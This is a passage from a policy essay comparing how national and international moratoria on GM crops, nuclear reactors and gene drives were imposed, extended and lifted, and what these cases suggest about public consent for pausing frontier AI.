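Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, planted GM soybeans while they were still illegal in Brazil. Farmers in neighbouring Argentina had been growing them legally since 1996, and seed was easy to carry over the border. Farmers can also save soybeans from one harvest and plant them the next year, so a small amount of smuggled seed soon became a large crop. Nobody could measure the illegal crop accurately, but estimates for the early 2000s ranged from about a tenth to a fifth or more of Brazil's soybeans, and were well above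 half for Rio Grande do Sul.

Brazil's President Lula took office in January 2003. His party had opposed GM crops, but a large illegal crop was weeks from harvest, and destroying it would have ruined many small farmers. In March he issued a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into law. The measure let farmers sell that year's crop. A second decree in September let them plant the seed they had saved, and a third extended that permission for another season. The government presented each decree as an exception. An industry-backed group estimated that the GM area grew from about 3 million hectares in 2003 to 5 million in 2004 and more than 9 million in 2005.

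In March 2005 Brazil's Congress passed a biosafety law that legalised GM soybeans. The law gave CTNBio the final word on safety and left wider questions of national interest to a council of ministers. It also permitted research on human embryonic stem cells, so legislators decided both controversies in one vote. GM varieties now account for nearly all of Brazil's soybeans.

Brazil passes the first and last consent tests. Defenders can fairly say that the scientists had cleared the crop in 1998 and that Congress finally confirmed their authority, and the law has lasted. Brazil fails the fourth test because, by the time Congress voted, a refusal would have meant uprooting millions of hectares of soy, which nobody seriously proposed. Soy growers had already made the decision by planting, and consumers, who had brought the original lawsuit, had little influence after that.

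This precedent is awkward for anyone who wants to pause AI development, since model weights are even easier to copy than soybeans. In both cases enforcement has to work early, because once copies have spread, the authorities can only decide whether to legalise their use.

### Kenya lifts its ban, and judges freeze the decision

Kenya had a 2009 biosafety law and a regulator, the National Biosafety Authority, when its cabinet banned GM food imports and open cultivation of GM crops on 8 November 2012. Weeks earlier, French researchers had reported tumours in rats fed GM maize, in a paper that the journal retracted the following year. The ban was to stay in force until a review had examined the long-term effects of GM food on health, according to the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (Kenya Law, 2025). A government taskforce delivered its report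 in 2014, but the government has never released it.

On 3 October 2022, during a severe drought and three weeks after President William Ruto took office, the cabinet lifted the ban and authorised GM white maize. It said it was following the taskforce's recommendation. This formally met the exit condition, but Kenyans had no way to check the cabinet's claim.

At least four petitions against the decision followed, and in December 2022 the High Court extended a freeze on it as a precaution. The Law Society of Kenya's petition went to a separate court for environmental cases, where Justice Oscar Angote dismissed it in October 2023. His judgment, *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others* (Kenya Law, 2023), is the best statement of the case for the regulators. He knew of no law that required the cabinet to consult the public before making policy, and he observed that it had not consulted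 anyone before imposing the ban either. The biosafety authority had advertised an application to release insect-resistant maize and had heard the public's views at a meeting before approving it. The Law Society complained of secrecy but had never asked for the information in writing. The judge found that Kenya had an adequate system for assessing whether GM maize was safe, though he did not rule on its safety himself, and that nobody could plant the maize without a further environmental licence.

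His remark about 2012 is hard to answer. If a cabinet can impose a ban without consulting anyone, its critics need to explain why it must consult people before lifting one. The best available reason is that wrongly lifting a ban may be harder to undo than wrongly imposing one, and the Court of Appeal later relied on a very similar argument.

In November 2024 another judge dismissed the remaining petitions, ruling that the Law Society's case had already settled the matter. Paul Mwangi, a lawyer who had brought one of the petitions, argued that it had not, partly because the cabinet had failed to consult Kenyans before lifting the ban, as The Standard's *Big win for Ruto as court paves way for GMO food* reported. The dismissal ended the High Court's freeze. Feed and seed companies took steps to import GM products, but the Court of Appeal soon issued an injunction, according to OFI Magazine's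 *Kenya's Court of Appeal issues injunction on genetically engineered products*.

On 7 March 2025 Kenya's Court of Appeal stopped any further move to permit imports or carry out the cabinet's decision until it had heard an appeal. The three judges considered what would happen if the opponents later won, without finding that the crops were dangerous or that the cabinet had acted unlawfully. The government's side had not disputed that GM crops are extremely difficult to withdraw, since the plants reproduce and cross with other varieties, and officials could not control seed at scale once farmers had it. On this reasoning, refusing to license next season's seed may achieve little. The judges thought "a couple of months" of delay was worth it and ordered a hearing in 2025.

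The freeze has now lasted 21 months. In June 2026, *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) still cited the March 2025 order as the latest ruling on imports. A court in Kisumu has separately stopped the commercial release of insect-resistant maize while it considers whether the Biosafety Act is constitutional.

Drought has also returned to Kenya, which may have to import about two million tonnes of maize in 2026–27, half of what it needs. Sihlobo (2026) complains in *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports* that the ban keeps out South Africa's mostly GM crop. He is a South African presidential envoy and the chief economist of a farm business group, so he has an interest in exports, but the shortage is real. The same kind of emergency prompted the cabinet to act in 2022, but four years later its decision has not made GM maize available.

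Cotton is the only GM crop that Kenya's regulator has approved for commercial growing, and farmers plant it in 30 dry counties, according to The Star's *No GMO will enter Kenya without approval, Government assures* (2026). Officials have also been travelling around the country to explain the technology. Capital FM's *NBA steps up nationwide campaign to counter GMO misinformation* (2026) cites a 2026 study that found divided opinion and gaps in public knowledge. The campaign might have done more good before the cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022.

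### India's halt with no way out

In October 2009, India's regulators cleared Bt brinjal, an insect-resistant aubergine that would have been the country's first GM food crop. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, did not accept their decision as final and held public hearings in seven cities in January and February 2010. Several thousand people came, including farmers, scientists, company representatives and campaigners, and the hearings were often noisy. On 9 February he announced a moratorium. Scientific American's *India's First GM Food Crop Held Up by Lawsuit* reports that there had been protests across the country and that the government then gave states a veto over field trials, which effectively stopped the trials for several years.

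Ramesh pointed out that scientists disagreed, that the developer had produced much of the safety data, and that the state governments that had replied to him were opposed or wary. He also saw no food shortage that required haste. He did not claim that the crop was harmful. Defenders of the regulators replied that the crop had been through years of tests under the official procedure, and that a minister who overrides the result after heated meetings gives companies little reason to follow the procedure next time.

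India's moratorium on Bt brinjal was to last until independent studies had established the crop's long-term safety to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals. This condition was hard to apply because Ramesh did not name the studies, say who would pay for them, appoint anyone to judge whether the public was satisfied, or set a date for a review. He left these questions open partly because he expected a new, independent biotechnology regulator to take them over. A 2013 government bill to create the regulator lapsed the next year when Parliament's term ended. Since then nobody has had the job of declaring the condition met, and a minister who lifted the moratorium anyway would take all the blame. Bangladesh approved Bt brinjal in 2013, and farmers there have grown it since 2014.

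India has also held up GM mustard, which scientists at Delhi University developed. One of them, Deepak Pental, says that it raises yields by 25 to 30%. The environment ministry approved its release in October 2022, but within weeks the Supreme Court told the government not to allow planting, as Mishra, Kumar and Mukherjee reported in *SC orders status quo on sowing of GM mustard*.

In July 2024, two judges of India's Supreme Court split on whether the approval of GM mustard was valid, but agreed that courts may review such decisions and that India needs a national policy on GM crops (Vision IAS, *Supreme Court delivers split verdict on approval of GM Mustard*, 2024). The court also told the government to check the records of experts who take part in these decisions and deal with any conflicts of interest (Supreme Court of India, 2024). The case then went to a three-judge bench, with hearings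 due to begin in April 2025 (Vajiram & Ravi, *India's Push for GM Food Crops*).

*More than weeds* (Prasanna, Kishnan and Ravikanth, 2026) still described the crop as "long-delayed" in August 2026. It reports critics' arguments that a herbicide-tolerant crop suits neither small farms that mix several crops nor the insects that pollinate them. The regulator had recommended release for four years from the date of the approval letter, as Mukherjee noted in *GM-free India alleges regulatory lapses in nod granted to DMH-11 mustard*. Unless someone renewed it, the approval ran out in October 2026, before any farmer had grown a commercial crop.

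Ministers began reviewing GM food crops in February 2026, but in December, according to *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026), the research firm BMI still described India as a complicated market with weak regulation. The government is divided. In July its agricultural research council helped to organise an expert meeting that called for a simpler approval process with deadlines for decisions, according to Prokerala's *Roundtable calls for science-based steps to expedite safe adoption* (2026). In November the commerce minister said that India had never allowed imports of GM products and would not in future, according to The New Indian Express' *India has never allowed import of GM products* (2026). His claim about past imports is doubtful, since the Supreme Court had already told the government to apply its labelling law to imported GM edible oil.

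Indian cotton farmers are planting an unapproved GM crop, as Brazil's soy growers did. India approved insect-resistant cotton in 2002, a few months after officials found farmers in Gujarat growing it illegally. An unapproved type that also tolerates herbicide is now spreading because it reduces the cost of weeding, according to Hindustan Times' *Why unapproved HTBt cotton production is spreading across India* (2026). ICAR, the government's agricultural research council, has said that the regulator has an application to release cotton of this kind. If the regulator approves it, this will be the second time that India has approved a GM cotton after farmers began growing it illegally.

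### The four cases compared

| | What forced the change | Were the crops then grown? | How the consent tests come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | New rules, trade pressure and a Commission ready to act alone | Hardly at all, though GM feed imports are large | Good on authority and information. Countries could refuse cultivation, and many did. Imports have lasted. |
| Brazil | Illegal planting | Yes, on nearly all soy land | Congress decided, but too late to refuse. The decision has lasted. |
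| Kenya | Drought and a new president | Not maize. Cotton had its own approval. | The cabinet probably had authority, but it did not consult the public or publish the evidence. The decision has not taken hold. |
| India | Nothing yet | Neither brinjal nor mustard | The public got a hearing before the halt. Nobody has decided to end it. |

No new discovery about safety ended any of these moratoria. Expert bodies in all four places had found at least some of the disputed crops safe enough to approve, often years before anything changed. Supporters of GM crops say this proves the delay was pointless. They also argue that the public had already consented in the ordinary way, through legislatures that passed biosafety laws and set up regulators to apply them, and that there is little point in having a regulator if every approval needs new public permission. The WTO panel and Justice Angote both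 gave this view some support. The panel faulted Europe for not following its own procedures, and the judge found that Kenya's regulator had followed its own procedures.

The legal argument is good, but it has still not been enough to get the crops planted in Kenya and India, partly because regulators were assessing safety while the public dispute was broader. Leny's account of the Kenyan dispute includes worries about health, companies controlling seed, patented genes spreading into farmers' fields, and GM crops drawing attention away from the poor soil and lack of fertiliser that keep yields low. Even a well-done safety assessment can't settle most of these concerns.

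Europe dealt with the wider objections better than the others, mainly by leaving people ways to refuse. Shoppers could read a label and governments could keep the crops out of their countries' fields, so the Commission's 2004 decision required little of people who disliked it. This also meant that Europe's farmers, including those who wanted the technology, went without most of it. In Brazil, farmers got the technology, but other people had little choice about it. Kenya's cabinet gave its opponents no way to refuse and did not show them the evidence it said it was relying on, and they went to court within ten days.

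## What happened when voters, commissions and public debates were asked about a moratorium?

Kenya's cabinet lifted its GM ban without consulting anyone, but other governments have asked the public. Swiss citizens voted in binding referendums on whether to halt new nuclear plants and GM crops. New Zealand gave its dispute over GM to a royal commission, a formal inquiry whose advice ministers can ignore. Britain held hundreds of open meetings on GM crops in the summer of 2003.

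The Swiss votes had the most force. Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional change by collecting 100,000 signatures. The proposal, called a popular initiative, passes if most voters and most cantons (the Swiss states) approve it. Opponents of a law passed by parliament need only 50,000 signatures to force a vote on it.

### Ten years without new reactors

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Swiss opponents of nuclear power launched two initiatives. One would have closed the country's existing plants, and the other barred the authorities from licensing new ones for ten years. Any plant without a federal building permit by 30 September 1986 counted as new. The government and both houses of parliament opposed both initiatives. On 23 September 1990 the phase-out failed with 47.1% of the vote, and the ten-year halt passed with 54.5%. Menzi (2010) records a turnout of 39.2%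 in *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg*, an entry in a handbook of Swiss votes, so only about a fifth of the electorate voted for the halt.

*Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (Buri and Schloeth, 1991) examines a survey of about 1,000 citizens taken after the vote. Among those who had voted, 266 said they had backed both initiatives, 191 had rejected both, and 83 had backed only the halt. Voters like these 83 decided the result. Most of the 83 thought that Switzerland would continue to need nuclear power and that giving it up would do intolerable economic damage, but they saw little to lose in waiting ten years. Among all supporters of the halt, the most common reason was to gain time or money for research into other sources of energy.

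Most people who voted for both initiatives, by contrast, saw the halt as a first step towards closing every plant. The halt's supporters were the kind of coalition that Herzog and Parson describe. The fixed term made this coalition possible, since people who would not vote for an exit were willing to vote for a temporary halt.

The halt expired in 2000 without anyone having to judge whether the alternatives were ready. Campaigners had submitted a new initiative in 1999 to stop construction for another ten years, but the country did not vote on it until 18 May 2003, when 58.4% of voters rejected it.

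This probably wasn't much of a change of mind. In the survey after the vote, most of those who had voted no still opposed building more plants, which was the main thing the initiative would have prevented. Nearly a third of them could give no reason for their vote. Menzi's *Kein zweiter Erfolg für AKW-Gegner* (2010) attributes the result to how little voters knew about the proposal. The initiative may also have been hurt by its design. It would have made it harder to run existing plants for more than 40 years, so voters who wanted to keep the old reactors but build no new ones had no good way to say so. The federal energy office (BFE), in *Ablehnung der beiden Atominitiativen am 18.05.03* (2003), took the result, together with the defeat of a second anti-nuclear initiative that day, as support for running the existing plants as long as they were safe.

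Switzerland's newest reactor dates from 1984, before the halt began, and no company built one in the seventeen years between the end of the halt and the vote to ban new plants. Under a new nuclear law, citizens could force a national vote on the basic licence for any new plant, so the end of the halt did not guarantee that any would be built. Power companies applied for three such licences in 2008, but the government suspended the applications after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 2016 voters rejected a faster exit from nuclear power, with about 45% in favour, according to DW's *Swiss reject quick nuclear exit*. In May 2017, 58.2% approved an energy law that banned new plants, with no end date, and let existing ones run as long as they remained safe.

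### The reactor ban goes back to the voters

The 2017 ban may be lifted within ten years of its adoption. A group from right-wing and centre-right parties and business launched the "Stop the Blackout" initiative, which would have changed the constitution. The government opposed the initiative but offered to remove the ban from the nuclear law instead. Parliament agreed on 18 June 2026, by a narrow margin in the larger chamber, as News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026) reported. The group then conditionally withdrew its initiative, according to SRF's *«Blackout stoppen»*.

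In October, opponents from the left and centre delivered more than 131,800 signatures, more than twice the number required. Switzerland will vote on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*, and the ban stays in force at least until then.

The case for lifting the ban rests mainly on winter electricity supply. Switzerland imported about 6.8 terawatt-hours in the winter of 2025–26, roughly a fifth of that season's consumption, and the gap could widen as old reactors close. The energy minister, Albert Rösti, argued in parliament that the country must keep the nuclear option open to secure its long-term supply (Euronews, *Switzerland heading towards referendum on new nuclear power plants*, 2026). Opponents answer that nuclear power is expensive and leaves radioactive waste, and that money spent on reactors can't go to renewables. Le News'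 *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that solar panels already generated more than 2 terawatt-hours last winter. The smaller chamber has asked for a report by the end of the year on what new plants would cost, so voters should have it before they decide.

The Swiss nuclear votes do very well on two of the consent tests, authority and whether the answer could have been no, since voters have given both answers. They do less well on information. The fifth test, whether the decision lasted and people accepted it, is harder to apply. Individual decisions have not lasted very long, and anyone planning a reactor that takes well over a decade to license and build has reason to worry about that. But the losers have accepted each result and collected signatures for the next vote, whereas Kenya's losers went to court. If acceptance means that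 people keep using the same procedure after losing, Switzerland has more of it than any other country in this record so far.

### A five-year GM halt that will last twenty-five

While writing a law on genetic engineering, the Swiss parliament rejected several proposals to suspend GM crops. Farmers, environmentalists and consumer groups then launched an initiative to keep farming free of genetic engineering for five years. Parliament's larger chamber split evenly on it, and the chamber's president cast the deciding vote against. On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters approved the initiative, on a turnout of 42.3%. It passed in every canton, which only one earlier initiative had done.

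The text put the five-year limit in the constitution (Fedlex, *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»*, 2005). It barred the import and sale of GM seed and plants for growing, and of GM animals for food production, but not field trials or imports of GM food and feed. No Swiss farmer was growing GM crops at the time, so the government argued that the halt would only deter biotechnology researchers.

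Many voters misunderstood the proposal. Hirter and Linder (2005), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*, found that 68% of those who voted believed they were deciding on a general ban on genetic engineering. Only about a third knew that the proposal concerned farming in Switzerland. Menzi's *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten* (2010) reports that about 13% of no voters had meant to reject genetic engineering, and so should have voted yes. The mistake did not change the outcome, because the initiative passed anyway, but it makes the size of the majority a poor measure of how many people wanted this particular moratorium. Three-quarters of yes voters gave opposition to genetic engineering as their main reason, though many of them only wanted to wait until its effects were clearer.

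Five days after the vote, the government responded to the request for more knowledge by commissioning a national research programme, NRP 59, on the benefits and risks of GM plants. The programme ran 30 projects between 2007 and 2011 and cost about 12 million francs, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk say scientists*. Eleven of the projects studied environmental risks from GM wheat, maize and strawberries.

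The research took longer than the moratorium was meant to last. The Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) announced that the government wanted to extend the moratorium by three years to allow time for the scientific groundwork, and parliament agreed. EKAH, the federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, explained that one reason for the extension was to have the programme's results before deciding.

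In August 2012 the researchers reported that they had found no risk to health or the environment, and almost no benefit to Swiss farmers from the crops then available. Under the terms of the government's request for more time, parliament could now decide, but it extended the halt again. Campaigners called the report biased and pointed out that the programme had not studied long-term risks (Informationsdienst Gentechnik's *Swiss GMO study based on industry data* (2012)). They were right about the long-term risks, but no programme designed to inform a decision within a few years could have studied them, and the same objection can be raised however long a study runs.

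After 2012 the reasons for extending the halt changed. The next extension was meant to give officials time to work out how GM and GM-free farming could coexist, perhaps with separate zones for GM crops, according to BAFU's *Legal bases and requirements*. Parliament extended the halt to 2021 but rejected the zones. The fourth extension, to 2025, came with an instruction to draft rules for newer methods such as gene editing (ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*). The fifth was meant to give time to finish them. A parliamentary committee proposed two years, but the government asked for five, and the larger chamber approved five by 153 votes to 42, as Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reported. Nobody in the smaller chamber voted against it. The halt now runs to the end of 2030, according to EFBS's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

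### Why one halt ended on time

Both moratoria began with a popular vote of about 55%, against the government's advice, and both had an end date. They differed mostly in who wanted the technology. Nuclear plants supplied about 40% of Swiss electricity in 2003, as Bierling reported for Swissinfo, and the business associations, the government and large majorities in parliament all opposed a second halt, so its supporters could get one only by winning another referendum. With GM crops, the people who would have used the technology supported the halt. The Swiss farmers' union had campaigned for it because it hoped that GM-free food would give its members an advantage over foreign competitors, and NRP 59 gave them little reason to think they were missing any benefit. Researchers could continue field trials, and traders could continue importing. Hardly anyone lost enough from an extension to fight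 it, so parliament could renew the halt by ordinary law.

The sunset clause therefore made the nuclear moratorium harder to renew but hardly affected renewal of the GM one. Frontier AI is more like nuclear power than GM crops in this respect, because rich companies want to build it and would campaign hard against renewing a moratorium.

It's less clear whether the extensions have public consent. In the 2005 campaign, opponents called the initiative dishonest, saying its backers really wanted a permanent ban and would still be arguing in five years that genetic engineering had no place in nature. That prediction was largely right, since the moratorium voters approved for five years will have lasted twenty-five. On the other hand, elected politicians made every extension, by large margins in 2025, and any group that objected could have forced a referendum with 50,000 signatures, but none did.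 This is weak evidence of support, but Britain and New Zealand never gave their citizens a comparable chance to object.

### New Zealand's royal commission

New Zealand's Labour-led government set up the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification in May 2000, under pressure from the Green Party, whose votes it needed in parliament. The commission's four members were a retired chief justice, a doctor, a biomedical scientist and an Anglican bishop. While they worked, companies and researchers agreed to hold back applications to release GM organisms and most applications for field trials.

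The inquiry took fourteen months and cost more than NZ$6 million. The commissioners held public meetings around the country, *hui* (Māori gatherings) and a forum for young people, and ran a telephone survey. They sat for thirteen weeks of formal hearings, in which about a hundred organisations and individuals with a recognised interest presented witnesses and could question each other's witnesses. Scientists on both sides of the debate over GM crops had to defend their evidence against well-prepared opponents. More than 10,000 members of the public sent in written submissions, and over nine in ten of them opposed genetic modification in some form.

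In July 2001 the commissioners recommended that New Zealand go ahead with GM anyway, preserving its opportunities and managing the risks case by case. They rejected both a GM-free country and unrestricted use. Many of those who had written in felt that the commission had invited their views and then ignored them. The commissioners could reasonably answer that their job was to weigh arguments, and that 10,000 people who chose to write were not a representative sample of a country of almost four million. But the invitation did not include that warning, and a government that asks an open question should probably say beforehand how it will use the replies.

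The commission had not recommended a general moratorium, but the government imposed one. In October 2001 it announced a two-year ban on applications for commercial release, while allowing contained research and tightly controlled field trials to proceed. Parliament wrote the ban into law in 2002, with an end date of 29 October 2003. Officials were to use the time to write new rules, including a procedure for releasing an organism subject to conditions. Ministers accepted the commission's main conclusion but added a halt for their own political reasons. When a body is only advisory, a government can add a halt that the body did not recommend, and it can also shorten or drop one that the body wants.

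The Greens demanded an extension as a condition of supporting the next government. Labour refused, and after the 2002 election it governed with another party's support. Polls suggested that most New Zealanders wanted the moratorium to stay, and thousands of people marched in Auckland in the weeks before it expired. It ended on the planned day. By then the government had the new rules ready, as it had said it would use the time to do.

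As with the Swiss reactors, the legal end of New Zealand's moratorium made almost no difference in practice, and no one has grown a GM crop commercially there since. A regulator must still approve each release, under a law that many researchers consider slow and expensive. Food exporters worry about the country's image with foreign buyers, and several local councils have added their own restrictions.

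The present law may still change. In December 2024 a National-led government introduced the Gene Technology Bill, which would create a new regulator, match scrutiny to risk, exempt some gene-edited organisms and stop councils from setting their own limits. In October 2025 a parliamentary committee recommended that the bill pass with changes. New Zealand First, one of the governing parties, had doubts about it, and the bill was still waiting for its second reading at the end of 2025.

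New Zealand passes the first consent test because ministers and parliament kept the decision, and it does better on the second than almost any other case. The commissioners were extremely well informed. The public was less so, though anyone could read the evidence. It is less clear whether New Zealand passes the fourth test. The commission could have recommended staying GM-free, but by 2003 the government had committed itself to the end date and kept to it despite opposition from most of the public. Nobody has really tested whether people accept the decision, because no farmer has yet planted a GM crop.

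### Britain's public debate

British seed companies agreed in 1999 not to grow GM crops commercially until scientists had finished large field trials on how the crops affected farmland wildlife. As the trials neared their end, a government advisory body recommended a national debate before ministers decided what to do next. The government agreed, put an independent board in charge of the debate, and roughly doubled the original budget of £250,000 after the board complained that it was too small. The debate, called *GM Nation?*, ran for about six weeks in June and July 2003.

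Anyone could take part. The board estimated that there were about 675 meetings, from large regional events to gatherings in village halls, and that perhaps 20,000 people attended. It received about 37,000 completed questionnaires, on paper and through its website. More than half of the respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and well over four-fifths were unhappy at the idea of eating GM food.

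The board expected critics to dismiss these people as activists, so as a check it had also recruited 77 people from varied backgrounds, leaving out anyone already active on the subject. It split them into ten groups, which each met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, the members researched GM crops on their own and kept diaries of what they found and thought.

The recruits began with milder and less settled views than the people at the open meetings. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept that GM crops might have some benefits, for medicine or for poor countries. They also grew more worried about the risks and more firmly opposed to Britain growing the crops soon. The board concluded that people's concerns tended to harden as they engaged with the subject. This is evidence against the assumption, made by some supporters of a technology, that the public objects only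 because it lacks information.

However, this evidence comes from 77 people over a fortnight, and what they learned depended on what they happened to read. A newspaper campaign against "Frankenstein foods" was recent, and campaigners had given the public far more material than scientists had. The groups' views might have changed differently if they had read different sources.

Researchers at the University of East Anglia, who evaluated the debate, surveyed a representative sample of about 1,360 people. About 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and about four in ten were neither for nor against. Large majorities shared some of the worries raised at the meetings, especially that nobody knew enough about long-term effects on health. Most respondents had never heard of *GM Nation?*. The open meetings therefore gave roughly the right direction of public opinion but greatly exaggerated its strength.

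### Who turns up

People who attend public meetings on seed licensing tend to care about it already. In Britain and New Zealand most of them were opponents, though a question that threatened jobs might attract mostly supporters. Holding more meetings doesn't correct this bias, because each one draws on the same pool of interested people. With 37,000 questionnaires, the British board could be very confident about the respondents' views, but the large number didn't make them representative of the public.

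It would still be a mistake to ignore the committed people who come to open meetings. They often know the subject well, and some of them, such as organic farmers whose crops might cross with a neighbour's, have more at stake than the average citizen. Open meetings are a good way to find out what the objections are, and they give anyone who wants to speak a chance to, whereas a recruited group excludes everyone the organisers did not pick. But open meetings can't show how many people share the objections. That takes a survey or a group chosen in advance, like the residents' panel in Cambridge or the citizens' assemblies that some people now propose for AI.

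Even with a perfect survey, British ministers would have had to decide how to count people who neither supported nor opposed the technology. If four in ten people give that answer, they may be content to let the government decide, or they may not have thought about it and may object strongly once the technology affects them. A referendum avoids this problem by counting only those who vote. Anyone who makes public support a condition for ending a moratorium, and measures it with an opinion poll, has to say how to count the undecided.

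The British government published its decision in March 2004, after field trials in which GM beet and oilseed rape had been worse for wildlife than conventional crops, and GM maize had been better. Ministers said there was no scientific case for a blanket ban or a blanket approval. They opposed growing the beet and the rape as farmers had managed them in the trials, and agreed in principle to one type of herbicide-tolerant maize, with conditions. They said they had listened to the public debate, and promised to consider labelling and ways of protecting other farmers' crops. But their decisions on each crop followed the trial results, with little visible influence from the debate.

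Three weeks later Bayer, the company behind the maize, dropped its plans to sell it in Britain, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. No GM crop has been grown commercially in Britain since. In 2025 England opened a simpler route for gene-edited plants by treating them separately from other GM crops, much as the EU has chosen to do.

*GM Nation?* did well on hearing people and badly on most of the other tests. It was poorly timed to inform anyone, since it closed three days before the government's own review of the science appeared and three months before the trial results. The government could not easily have said no, because EU law did not yet let ministers refuse GM crops merely on the grounds that the public disliked them. The board's members knew they had no power over the outcome. Apart from their views on the crops, participants most often told the board that they suspected the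 government had already made up its mind.

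## What have the attempts to impose a moratorium on gene drives produced?

Swiss voters could decide about GM crops for themselves because the crops mostly stay where farmers plant them. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population and across borders. Campaigners have therefore been asking international bodies for a moratorium since 2016, without success. Parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted conditions for releases instead, and in October 2025 the conservation union IUCN rejected a moratorium by a single vote. Burkina Faso's government did impose a halt in August 2025, but the malaria project it stopped had not released any gene-drive mosquitoes.

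### How a gene drive spreads

Mosquitoes, like people, have two copies of most genes and pass one at random to each offspring, so a change in one copy reaches about half of them. *A Culturally Grounded Method for Dialogue Between Indigenous Peoples and Researchers* explains that some genes are naturally inherited more often than this. Biologists can now build such genes with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The altered gene carries the instructions for the cutting enzyme. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the enzyme cuts the unaltered copy, and the cell repairs the break using the altered copy as a template. Both copies then carry the change, so nearly all offspring inherit it.

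Suppose that 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population are altered, that the mosquitoes mate at random, and that the change neither helps nor harms them. If mosquitoes with one altered copy pass it to 50% of their offspring, the share of altered copies stays at about 1%. If they pass it to 98%, a share *p* in one generation becomes *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.98 in the next. The first term covers mosquitoes with two altered copies, which always pass one on, and the second covers mosquitoes with one.

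| Generation | Altered share at 50% inheritance | Altered share at 98% inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 14% |
| 6 | 1% | 43% |
| 8 | 1% | 88% |
| 10 | 1% | over 99% |

Malaria mosquitoes can go through ten generations in about a year. A drive in the wild would probably take longer to spread, because villages are far apart and some mosquitoes will have mutations that block the cut. A drive can spread even a change that harms the species carrying it, so it can be used against that species. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive that makes female malaria mosquitoes sterile had spread through caged populations within 7 to 11 generations and wiped them out. Nobody has reported releasing an engineered gene drive into the wild.

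A government that licensed the release of a gene drive that spreads indefinitely would also be deciding for its neighbours, who could do very little once the insects arrived. Burkina Faso, for example, has six neighbours, and mosquitoes cross its borders freely. In Mali, researchers have caught malaria mosquitoes high above the ground, in winds that could carry them more than a hundred kilometres in a night. Some laboratories are working on drives that would eventually die out or stay in one area.

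### What the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed

Almost every country except the United States belongs to the Convention. At its 2016 conference in Cancún, more than 160 campaigning groups called for a moratorium on gene drives. Governments declined, and agreed only that their existing advice on precaution might apply to some gene-drive organisms.

The campaigners tried again at the 2018 conference in Egypt. African governments, several of which saw gene drives as a possible way to fight malaria, opposed a ban. The compromise, decision 14/19, called on governments "to apply a precautionary approach" and to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even in experiments, only if three conditions were met. The particular case must have had a scientifically sound risk assessment. Measures to avoid or limit harm must be in place, "as appropriate". And, "where appropriate", the consent of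 indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected must be "sought or obtained", in line with national circumstances and law.

One of the decision's three names for that consent is "free, prior and informed consent", a standard from indigenous rights law. It requires that a community agree without pressure, before the project starts, and with the relevant facts. *Emerging trends in genome editing of wild animals*, a review of the science and its governance, adds that the standard calls for continuing dialogue and for letting communities influence a project's design. Lawyers disagree about whether the standard gives a community a veto.

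The decision in effect set conditions for lifting a moratorium without imposing one, and its wording made it easy for both sides to welcome. Campaigners could point to strict-sounding conditions and to the first global recognition that communities should have a say in gene drives, while researchers could point out that nothing in it stopped them. On a literal reading, "sought or obtained" lets a government ask a community, get a refusal and go ahead anyway. The Convention did not appoint anyone to judge whether a country had met the conditions, so each government judges for itself.

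Since then the Convention has mostly worked on ways to govern the technology. In 2022 its members called for international cooperation, training and the sharing of technology in synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, which includes gene drives. In 2024 the parties to its biosafety treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives.

Chauhan (2026) reported in *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* that preparatory talks for the 2026 conference, COP17, had produced only mixed consensus on synthetic biology. COP17 closed in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October with agreement on all the major texts. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) analysed outcomes including finance, genetic data and harmful subsidies, but had no separate heading for gene drives. A worldwide moratorium would surely have had one, so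 the 2018 conditions probably remain the Convention's main position.

### One vote short at IUCN

IUCN is unusual in that governments and campaigning groups both vote in it. It has more than 1,500 members, including 92 states and over 1,100 national non-governmental organisations (NGOs), according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). Its resolutions are not legally binding, but conservation agencies and funders pay attention to them.

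In 2004 IUCN's members called for a moratorium on releasing GM organisms until someone had shown them to be safe "beyond reasonable doubt", according to Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GM crops. In 2016 the members adopted a resolution telling IUCN not to endorse gene-drive research until it had assessed the implications. Save Our Seeds' *No "Undo Button" for Nature* (2025), a campaign press release, says that members rejected the use of gene drives that year, which is too strong, because the resolution was closer to a conditional pause.

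In 2021 IUCN postponed a decision and began drafting a policy. It convened what it called a citizens' assembly, and two rounds of review brought in more than 800 comments, according to Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025). Revive & Restore funds genetic work on wildlife and wanted the policy to pass. The German environment ministry and an American foundation paid for the drafting, and IUCN says it firmly decided not to ask companies or campaigners for money. However, it hired the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology to train and facilitate the assembly. This was an odd choice, however well the centre did the job, because the centre is devoted to biotechnology and the people it was teaching were still deciding what to think about it.

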